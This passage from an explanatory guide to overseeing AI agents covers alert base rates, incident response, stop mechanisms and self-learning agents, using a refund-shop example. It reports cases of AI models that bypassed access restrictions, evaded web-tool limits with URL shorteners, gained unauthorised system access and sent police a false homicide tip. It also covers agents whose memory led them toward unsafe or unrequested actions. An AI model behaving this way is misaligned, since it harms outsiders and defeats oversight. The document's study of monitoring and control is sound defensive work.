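A monitor that judges each payment separately has a different problem. Wrong payments are normally rare, so most of its alerts can be false. Suppose 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good ones. Of 2,000 payments a day, 20 are wrong, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 good ones. The clerk gets 117 alerts a day, of which 18, or 15%, are real. Checking them at two minutes each takes 3.9 hours.

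In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are wrong, *h* the monitor's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, false alarms from the many good payments far outnumber real alerts. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% would lift the share of real alerts only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would lift it to 48% and reduce the checking time to 1.3 hours. The share of real alerts falls as the agent improves. If only one payment in a thousand is wrong, the original monitor produces 102 alerts a day, fewer than two of them real, and a clerk who has seen 50 false alarms in a row may well stop reading closely.

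The monitor is clearly worth having for the shop, even though 85% of its alarms are false. The checks cost about €98 a day in labour at €25 an hour, and the 18 wrong payments are worth €900. Checking every payment would take 66.7 hours. A two-minute check costs about 83 cents, so checking a single payment is worthwhile whenever the probability of an error multiplied by the amount exceeds 83 cents. That means a probability above about 1.7% for a €50 refund, or about 0.33% for a €250 refund.

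This calculation assumes that the clerk gets to each alert within 30 minutes and always recognises a wrong payment. An alert arrives roughly every 12 minutes, day and night, so without a night shift the shop would have to hold flagged payments until morning, and most of the customers kept waiting would be honest. If the clerk recognises only 80% of the wrong payments flagged, the share that the monitor and clerk catch together falls from 90% to 72%. The monitor's own figures need testing too, and the planted claims used to test the clerk can do this with no extra work.

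An unusually high number of alerts is itself a warning. The monitor raises about five alerts an hour on an ordinary day, but about 11 an hour if one payment in ten is wrong. At that rate, the clerk should look for a common cause before working through the alerts one by one. This works only for errors the monitor can detect, so the monitor also needs the warehouse scans.

### From alarm to restart

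The response to an alarm has eight parts: confirming the fault, ranking its severity, containing it, preserving the logs, repairing the harm, notifying those who need to know, finding the cause, and deciding whether to restart. For an agent that pays money, it would be a mistake to work through these strictly in order, finishing each before starting the next.

An overseer should make only a quick, rough check to confirm a fault, and halt the payments if still unsure. Once a total fault has lasted 30 minutes, each further minute makes about €69 unrecoverable, which is more than a mistaken halt of 20 minutes costs. The logs need saving before anyone repairs the database, because the repair may overwrite the false return records needed to explain what happened. Notification shouldn't wait for a full explanation, because the software supplier may have other customers with the same fault.

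A plan for the refund agent fits on one page. The time limits run from the alarm unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step | What happens | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Compare five recent refunds with the warehouse scans. If still unsure, treat the alarm as real. | Refund overseer on duty | 3 minutes |
| Rank severity | Level 1: a single error. Level 2: several errors, all payments still cancellable. Level 3: money already lost, customer data exposed, or a group of customers treated unfairly. | Refund overseer | 5 minutes |
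| Contain | Level 1: cancel the payment. Levels 2 and 3: halt the agent and cancel all payments from the past 30 minutes. | Refund overseer; the shift leader if nobody answers the alarm for 5 minutes | 7 minutes, or 12 if the shift leader takes over |
| Preserve logs | Copy the agent's logs, order records, scans and settings to storage that nobody can edit. | Engineer on call | 1 hour, and before any repair |
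| Repair harm | Pay honest customers whose refunds the halt cancelled. Correct wrong refusals. Ask overpaid customers to return the money. | Shift leader | 24 hours; 5 working days for overpayments |
| Notify | Tell the head of customer service, the software supplier and affected customers. Check for legal reporting duties. | Shift leader for the first call; then the head of customer service | 15 minutes; 4 hours; 24 hours |
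| Find the cause | Write down what failed, and why no earlier safeguard caught it. | Engineer, with someone from another team | First finding in 24 hours; full account in 10 working days |
| Decide on restart | Run the claims from the fault through a test copy. Restart with lower limits for the first day. | Head of customer service | None |

The first three limits fit the timing test. If the alarm sounds ten minutes after a total fault begins, the overseer will have cancelled the payments by minute 17, or the shift leader will have done so by minute 22 if the overseer doesn't act. The restart has no deadline because a deadline would push people to switch the agent back on before they understand the fault. The roughly 83 new claims arriving every hour will already put pressure on them to do so. A small organization can give several of these jobs to one person, but someone other than the engineer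 who made the repair should decide on the restart.

### A false tip to the police

A well-funded AI company can also miss a fault for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

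The form that drew most attention was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about killings. On 18 July 2026 a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article on a small site that collects AI failures, reports that the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

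Anthropic's rules barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but no rule covered forms in general. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That seems plausible given the task, but a detective who read the tip would have had no way to tell.

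No detective read the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of it until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company called the police nine days later, on 7 October, while Anthropic's account gives 8 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

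Anthropic had a transcript of the run but was looking elsewhere, so the delay had little to do with missing logs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that a review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which models attack a practice system and should have no internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to tests with intended access, looking first for serious intrusions and then for milder misbehaviour. Starting with the most dangerous cases was sensible, but it meant that a false statement to the police was reached late in the review. The blocking monitor described earlier might not have helped, since it checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, and this model was supposed to be online.

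Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

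Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. There was therefore one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, a much more severe base-rate problem than the refund clerk's. People would have needed more than 300,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at two minutes each, so a second automated stage is almost unavoidable at this scale. Its weakness is that nobody knows how many incidents a model misses when it reviews transcripts of other models from the same company.

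When Anthropic found the police tip, it shut down the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It also went much further than this case required by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes it harder for the company to learn how its models behave on the real web, but restricting what the models can reach is safer if the monitor can't yet find the faults.

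The notification is easier to criticise. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that it informed the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". Under a response plan with a separate time limit for notification, the company would have told them earlier, with a less complete account. After 72 days, another nine probably made no difference to this tip, but a delay like that could matter if investigators were already following a false lead.

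Rijo points out that Anthropic investigated itself, and that it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts in this review or the share of runs with such behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often its models behave this way. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tool on the cases in the report, the tool stopped all of them, but a tool built with those cases in mind should do so. It would be more informative to know what share of new misbehaviour the tool stops and how often it raises false alarms.

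The table matches what went wrong and what Anthropic did about it with the closest checklist questions.

| Failure or remedy | Closest checklist question |
|---|---|
| Failure: the rules covered purchases and logins but not forms | Both lists: specific control measures for self-learning or autonomous systems |
| Failure: nobody checked the form before the model sent it | Pilot list: moments or tools for human intervention; dropped from ALTAI's oversight questions |
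| Failure: nobody noticed the tip for 72 days | Both lists: detection and response mechanisms |
| Failure: police heard nine days after discovery | None on notifying outsiders; response mechanisms come closest |
| Remedy: shut down the testing process | Both lists: stop button or procedure |
| Remedy: turn off live internet access for all internal evaluations | Pilot list: abort in part; ALTAI: human-in-command |
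| Remedy: add a validation step to future tests | Pilot list: moments or tools for human intervention |
| Remedy: build a tool that blocks such actions | Both lists: detection and response mechanisms |

In July, Anthropic could truthfully have answered yes to ALTAI's question about detection and response, since it kept transcripts and had begun to review them. ALTAI has no question about how long detection takes. The pilot list's wording, "which mechanisms", would have produced a fuller answer, but a team could still describe its mechanisms in detail without mentioning time. Users of the lists should add two figures: the longest time a fault could go unnoticed, and the time from discovery to the first call to those affected.

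### An outside view of the monitoring

Outsiders rarely see how well a company's monitoring works. One exception is a review from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. That argument relies partly on monitoring the company's internal use of Claude.

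METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

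That last judgement is the most useful one for anyone assessing a company's answers from outside, because it suggests that published descriptions can make monitoring look better than it is. METR's view was also limited. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The Risk Report dates from August, before Anthropic found the police tip, so the review does not cover how the company handled that case.

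Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first scan had not included, which led it to the fourth intrusion. The shop could get a little of this benefit by asking its accountant to pick 50 refunds and request the full record of each. Any record that the staff couldn't produce would count as a finding.

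### Who must report an incident, and how soon?

Legal reporting duties cover only a few of these events. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. This means a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An indirect link between the system and the harm is enough. The Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 give the example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on a system's wrong analysis of a medical image.

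California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies instead to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. They must report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception.

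| Duty | Event | Latest report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident, general rule | 15 days after becoming aware | In practice from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days after becoming aware | As above |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware | As above |
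| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Since 1 January 2026 |

The postponement of the high-risk rules determines when Article 73 applies. Its time limits are maximums, and a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Saving the logs before a repair serves the same purpose. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

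Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

The false tip probably falls outside all of these definitions, since nobody was hurt and the police lost no data. Even if a 15-day rule had covered it, Anthropic would have met the deadline, because it called the police nine days after discovering the fault and the 72 days before discovery wouldn't have counted. Such deadlines put pressure on companies that know about an incident and stay silent, but do little to make companies detect incidents sooner. If anything, they slightly favour poor monitoring, because the deadline never starts to run if the company doesn't notice the fault.

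Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 applies to the shop, but data protection law may. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the agent sent one customer's address and order history to another, the head of customer service would have three days to assess the case and, if necessary, report it. The false return records are a less obvious case. They are inaccurate data about identifiable customers, and accidental alteration of personal data can count as a breach, so if the shop decides not to report them, it should at least record why.

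## What makes a stop mechanism safe?

A safe stop mechanism must end the harm without adding to it, and must work even when the agent has broken down. The shop's response plan gives the overseer seven minutes to contain a fault and treats the halt as a single step. But when someone halts the refund agent, it will have payments on their way to customers, half-finished claims and jobs scheduled for later. A stop that ignores these can refund one customer twice and another not at all.

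### When stopping does harm

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state, without further unacceptable harm. Machine builders have long had to work out what that state is, because switching off the power is sometimes unsafe. The European Commission's guide to the EU's machinery rules says that some components may need power after the machine has stopped, for example to keep a raised part from falling. Cooling systems and dust extractors may also have to keep running.

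For automated vehicles, the equivalent is the *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A car parked at the kerb normally meets this definition, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it. Designers therefore often program a car to pull over.

Pulling over after a crash can be dangerous, as it was in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator the following month, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's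 driverless permits on 24 October. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash.

The car was already in its safest available state when it first stopped. Its stop procedure did harm because it included a further movement, which the software chose after misjudging what had happened. Stopping the refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop's halt triggers a clean-up routine that looks up each recent payment in the order database and cancels those without a recorded return. Because of the database fault, the routine would find a return for every false claim and let those payments through.

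For the refund agent, a safe state could mean that:

- no new payment leaves the shop;
- the shop has cancelled every payment from the past 30 minutes, or a person is checking it;
- every open claim is in a queue that staff can read without the agent;
- waiting customers have received a message about the delay.

Even in this state, an eight-hour halt delays about 667 refunds and costs roughly €1,330, if each late refund costs €2 in goodwill, as assumed earlier. That is far less than the €31,250 lost in a total fault of the same length, but it is a good reason to switch the agent back on once the shop has fixed the problem.

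### What machine builders have worked out

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), a technical note from the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, explains them briefly. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the shop.

| Category | On a machine | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the drives at once; the machine stops without control | Revoke the agent's access to payments at once, whatever it is doing |
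| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Let the agent finish or undo its current claim, then revoke its access |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its access in place |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to both Kollmorgen's note and the first edition of the international standard for them, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996). A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the machine may start again if the control system fails. A paused agent that still has access to the bank has the same weakness, so category 2 suits planned maintenance better than emergencies.

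The choice between the other two depends on how far the shop trusts the agent. A category 1 stop leaves less work unfinished, but it relies on a faulty system to work properly for a little longer. With a limit of one minute, the shop risks one or two more wrong payments, which is acceptable for a database fault. If an outsider might have taken control of the agent, the shop should cut off the agent's access immediately and deal with any unfinished work afterwards.

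ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, contains several rules that carry over well to software. A single human action must trigger the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting it must not start the machine. It is also a backup, so a manufacturer can't use it as a substitute for guards. Likewise, the shop still needs payment limits even if it has a stop mechanism.

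Perhaps the most useful rule is that the designer should weigh the consequences of stopping the system in advance, so that nobody has to do it before pressing the button. A clerk who must first decide whether stopping is fair to the customers in the queue will hesitate while the losses grow.

To be "available at all times", a stop control must be ready to use without any preparation. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) rejects as an emergency stop a device sold with small machines such as bench drills. The device has a hinged flap with a red button on the outside, and pushing the red button makes the flap press the real stop button underneath. The flap can stay open, and then the red button can't press the real one. A stop button on a web page has a similar defect if the clerk's session expires overnight and the clerk has to find a password before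 using it.

ISO 13850 exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and some AI systems are similar. For example, nobody can interrupt a monthly credit-scoring program in time if it finishes within seconds. Its team would do better to answer "no" to ALTAI's stop question and describe how they check the scores before anyone uses them.

### Abort entirely

One question on the pilot list was whether the stop procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts it in part or delegates control to a human. Aborting it entirely is right when nobody knows the cause of the problem yet and the work can wait. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, was in that position on 1 August 2012, had no procedure for stopping, and lost more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight settled the case without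 admitting or denying the findings.

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on its order router, the system that sends customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new kind of order switched it on. The old code used to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the code. Now the code kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

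Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it misbehaved. Its staff left the router connected to the market while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse because the old code started running on those too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Even a crude stop after five minutes, without knowing the cause, would probably have saved most of the money.

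Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but Knight had not designed such messages as alarms and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight's unwanted positions, long and short combined, eventually came to about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within a second, which is too fast for a human overseer to react but not for an automatic stop. Knight already had such a stop for certain strategies of one trading group.

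The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating a rule that had required brokers to control such risks since 2011. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific about stopping. They require a *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. This would have helped Knight, whose staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

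A kill function still can't undo a completed trade. At Knight, it would have stopped further orders but could not have reversed the thousands already filled. The refund shop, by contrast, has half an hour to take a payment back.

### Abort in part

A partial stop lets useful work continue, but it is safe only if the operator knows which operations the fault affects. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to judge this twice in 2026. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways six times in April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In the first pause, in May, Waymo took its cars off freeways while it updated their software but kept them running on surface streets, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

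The problem came back. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, despite the Technopolis headline, and Waymo itself extended the pause to its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway rides had been available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

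Waymo was right not to limit its stop to California. The state regulator's powers end at the border, but a car that misreads a closed lane in California will presumably misread one in Texas. The type of road is a better boundary for the stop because the fault depends on it.

It is harder to say whether the cars should have stayed on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars give more than half a million rides a week there. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, a total halt would have moved many passengers into cars with a worse safety record. But the figure is an average over all conditions, and city streets have roadworks too. To justify the partial stop fully, Waymo would need to show how often its cars enter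 closed sections of city streets.

For machines with several zones, the Commission's machinery guide requires designers to make sure that a zone still running can't create a hazard in one that has stopped. At the shop, the overseer might hold all payments but let the agent keep answering messages. Unless someone changes its instructions, the agent may tell customers that their money is on its way. The partial stop should therefore also replace the agent's replies about payment with a fixed message about the delay.

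Some partial stops would let through many of the false refunds caused by the database fault. If the overseer noticed that many false refunds were for headphones and blocked only those, the agent would still refund customers for shoes they had kept. When the overseer can't yet say which claims are affected, it is better to stop all payments and release some later.

### Delegate control to a human

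Passing the work to people is appropriate when the work can't wait and there are enough people to do it. The refund agent's 83 claims an hour would keep three reviewers almost fully occupied, but the shop has only one overseer on duty.

One person with no other work can decide 30 claims an hour, so the queue would grow by about 53 an hour and reach 427 after eight hours. Three reviewers brought in the next morning could decide 90 claims an hour, only about seven more than arrive, and would need 64 hours to catch up. A stop procedure that simply "delegates control to a human" would leave this shop with a growing queue and a clerk too busy to investigate the fault.

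The people who take over also need better information than the agent had. If the order database is broken, three experienced reviewers would approve the same false returns the agent did unless they could see the warehouse scans. The handover also has to include what the agent has already done on each claim. A clerk who receives only the complaint and the order can't tell whether the agent sent the money just before the halt, and may send it again.

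For most faults, the shop should combine all three options, although the pilot list's wording suggests choosing one. It can stop payments completely, let the agent send a fixed reply, and hand over only urgent claims, such as those from customers who need the money for rent. If one claim in twenty is urgent, the shop would hand over about four an hour, which is eight minutes' work.

### Stopping software step by step

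A simple machine may have one power supply. An agent can have several ways of acting, some of which continue to work after its main program has ended, so closing the program isn't enough. A full stop takes six steps:

| Step | At the shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new actions | The payment service refuses every payment the agent requests. | If the block is part of the agent's own program, it can fail along with it. |
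| 2. Revoke credentials | The shop cancels the keys and passwords that give the agent access. | A key that stays valid for another hour would allow 83 more payments, worth about €4,170. |
| 3. Cancel queued and scheduled jobs | The shop freezes delayed payments, automatic retries and any timer that restarts the agent. | A retry at midnight sends the payments that the halt interrupted. |
| 4. Stop copies and sub-agents | The shop halts every running copy and every helper program the agent has started. | Staff miss one server, as Knight's technician did. |
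| 5. Finish or undo half-done transactions | Staff compare the agent's log with the bank's list of payments and settle each difference. | The customer has the money but the order still looks unpaid, so the agent pays again after the restart. |
| 6. Keep the logs | The shop saves the logs and the agent's working memory before it shuts down the servers. | Closing the program erases the explanation of what it was doing. |

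One button should carry out the first four steps, so that nobody has to remember their order under pressure. It should also save the working memory before closing any program, provided the payment block is already in place. The fifth step needs a person and can take hours. It is much easier if the shop has given each refund a unique reference number and the payment service will not pay the same number twice, because the shop can then resend an uncertain payment without risking a duplicate refund.

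The second step can go wrong if the agent's credential is the only one that can cancel payments, because revoking it also prevents the shop from recovering the money. The overseer therefore needs a separate credential that can cancel payments but not make them.

None of these steps should depend on the agent. Typing "stop all refunds" into its chat window works only if the faulty agent follows the instruction. It may have crashed or misunderstand the message, and some systems could even have reasons to avoid being stopped. The block should be set at the payment service or the bank, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent also shouldn't be able to create new keys for itself or start new servers. A phone number for the bank's payments desk is a sensible last resort if the shop's own network is down.

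The screens the overseer relies on need some independence too. Knight's main risk monitor fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading volumes were high, which was when Knight most needed it.

Machine builders also consider what happens if the stop control breaks. On some machines, workers trigger the emergency stop by pulling a rope along the production line. Under the 1996 edition of the ISO standard, the machine must normally stop by itself if that rope snaps. The shop could do the same by having the payment service accept the agent's requests only while it receives a regular signal from the overseer's workstation. If the signal disappears for five minutes, payments stop. Network failures would then cause some needless halts, but the shop can tolerate them.

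### Should the stop cancel recent payments?

Blocking new payments leaves about 42 earlier ones that the shop can still cancel, so the shop has to decide in advance whether the stop button should cancel those too.

Suppose the overseer presses it 17 minutes after a total fault begins. About 24 of the 42 payments are wrong, and the other 18 went to honest customers just before the fault. Cancelling everything saves about €1,180 and costs €36 in goodwill, since staff can pay the 18 honest customers again later. In general, if *w* is the share of the payments that are wrong, cancelling them all is worthwhile when

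50*w* > 2(1 − *w*),

which is true whenever *w* is above about 4%. Even a fault that affects one payment in ten passes that test. The overseer won't know the share in the first few minutes, so the button should cancel recent payments by default.

The result depends on the assumption that a late refund costs the shop €2 in lost goodwill. If it cost €10, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and in a partial fault it would make sense to check a few payments before cancelling them all.

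Either way, a clerk must be able to cancel all the payments with a single command, because there wouldn't be time to cancel them one by one.

### How to test the stop

The timed drills described earlier test whether the overseer reacts fast enough. The stop mechanism needs a separate test, most simply by pressing the button on the live system. A five-minute halt at a quiet time delays about seven refunds and costs €14. To test cancellation without affecting customers, the shop can send a few payments to its own account beforehand and exempt real payments from cancellation during the drill.

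The results to record are how many payments leave after the stop button is pressed, how many test payments are cancelled, how long it takes for every copy to stop, and how many duplicate payments occur after the restart. If even one payment leaves after the block has taken effect, the agent has a route nobody knew about.

Some drills should start with something already broken, such as a frozen agent, an outage of the shop's log-in service, or an extra copy of the agent that an engineer started on an unlisted server. Checking that existing controls work doesn't reveal which controls are missing. According to the SEC, when Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, they largely listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

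A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop mechanism is reliable. If the stop works in 12 monthly drills out of 12, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. The shop can reach 59 in two months by running an automatic drill every night on a test copy, while keeping the monthly live drill to catch differences between the copy and the real system. The count restarts after any change to the agent's tools or payment service, because the change may have created a new way for the agent to reach the money.

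### Who may press it, and who may restart?

The shop should let many people stop the agent and very few restart it. The 1996 ISO standard requires emergency stop devices to be easy to use for the operator "and others who may need to operate them". At the shop, those others include the warehouse worker who sees that the returned parcels don't exist. A mistaken halt does little harm, so there is little reason to make that worker find a manager first. The system should record who pressed the button, mainly so that the overseer can ask what the person saw. Choosing a partial stop takes more knowledge of the system, so it should be left to the overseer.

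A confirmation question such as "Are you sure?" helps prevent accidental stops, like the protective collar around the stop button on some machines. The Commission accepts measures against accidental use only if they don't impair access. One extra click is probably harmless, but a form that requires a reason before the halt is not.

Restarting the agent should take two separate decisions, as it does on a machine. Someone first releases the stop, and a separate action then starts the agent. Under the 1996 ISO standard, a machine also cannot restart until someone has reset every emergency stop that was pressed. If the overseer and the accountant have both halted the refund agent, perhaps for different reasons, each should have to confirm that their own reason no longer applies. Each also needs a deputy, because otherwise the agent could stay off for a week while one of them is on holiday.

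In the response plan, the head of customer service decides on the restart. That person hears the complaints about late refunds and so has a reason to hurry. The finance manager, whose budget suffers if the fault returns, should therefore have to agree. Both need evidence that the repair works, not just that someone has made one. California's DMV noted that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed the incidents in May. It will now keep the freeway ban until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective.

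A repair can also be too narrow. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem, but according to the SEC it didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Before a restart, the shop should test the agent with other kinds of false records as well as the claims from the latest fault.

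The restart can cause trouble if the agent works through the whole backlog at once. After an eight-hour halt, 667 claims worth about €33,000 are waiting, and the agent might pay them all within minutes. If the repair has failed, the overseer would then have half an hour to find the wrong payments among hundreds. With the cap of 100 refunds an hour, the agent would clear the backlog in about 40 hours while keeping up with new claims. That is slow, but staff can pay the most urgent claims by hand, and the shop can raise the cap once a few hundred refunds have matched the warehouse scans.

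## What changes when the system learns or acts on its own?

A trained overseer, a working alarm and a tested stop are useful only if the team knows how its system behaves. That knowledge goes out of date if the refund agent keeps learning. If the agent acts without approval, it can use any tool it has access to before a clerk looks at the screen. Both checklists call for special measures in these cases but don't specify any, so a team has to work out its own.

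A system that learns poses a different problem from one that acts on its own. A spam filter can do little damage even if it learns every day, while a refund agent pays out €100,000 a day without learning at all.

### What a stop leaves in place

A stop mechanism ends the agent's actions but doesn't erase what it has learned. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on past claims and reads them before it decides new ones. Customers who get their money leave good ratings, so after a few weeks the agent has written notes in favor of paying almost everyone. A clerk notices and halts the agent. When it restarts the next morning, it loads the same notes and keeps paying the same kinds of claims.

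*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar fault, where a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback and the agent starts offering refunds nobody requested. The paper distinguishes four parts of an agent that can change with experience. To undo a bad lesson, the shop has to restore every part that changed.

| Part | How it might change at the shop | What to save |
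|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retrains it on last month's claims. | The exact model version |
| Memory | The notes come to favour generous refunds. | A dated copy of the notes |
| Tools | The agent writes a script for looking up parcels and uses it again. | The script and its permissions |
| Workflow | The agent drops the warehouse check because claims then close faster. | The sequence of steps and the settings |

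Teams are most likely to overlook an agent's memory. Notes alone can change an agent's behaviour, even if a team says the agent isn't self-learning because nobody retrains the model. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from its earlier work over three rounds, with no change to the model. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at the start, but only 54.4% when it was given the summaries.

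The researchers also tested seven leading models from 2025 by giving them records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had led to good results in the records, although it went against the interests of the user or the business. This shows that a capable model can draw the wrong lesson from a history of satisfied customers. The percentage doesn't estimate how often a real agent would go wrong, because the researchers wrote the records by hand for 40 selected cases.

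Retraining had a slower effect. When Shao and colleagues let small models train themselves on tasks the models had generated, safety scores gradually fell over 200 training steps. The change at any single step may not look alarming, so the shop should compare each new version with the last one that people examined and approved.

### Updates, reviews and rollback

*Version control* means keeping a numbered copy of every version and recording which version produced each decision. For an agent, one version number should cover the model, memory, tools and workflow. Otherwise the shop might restore last month's model but leave this month's notes in memory.

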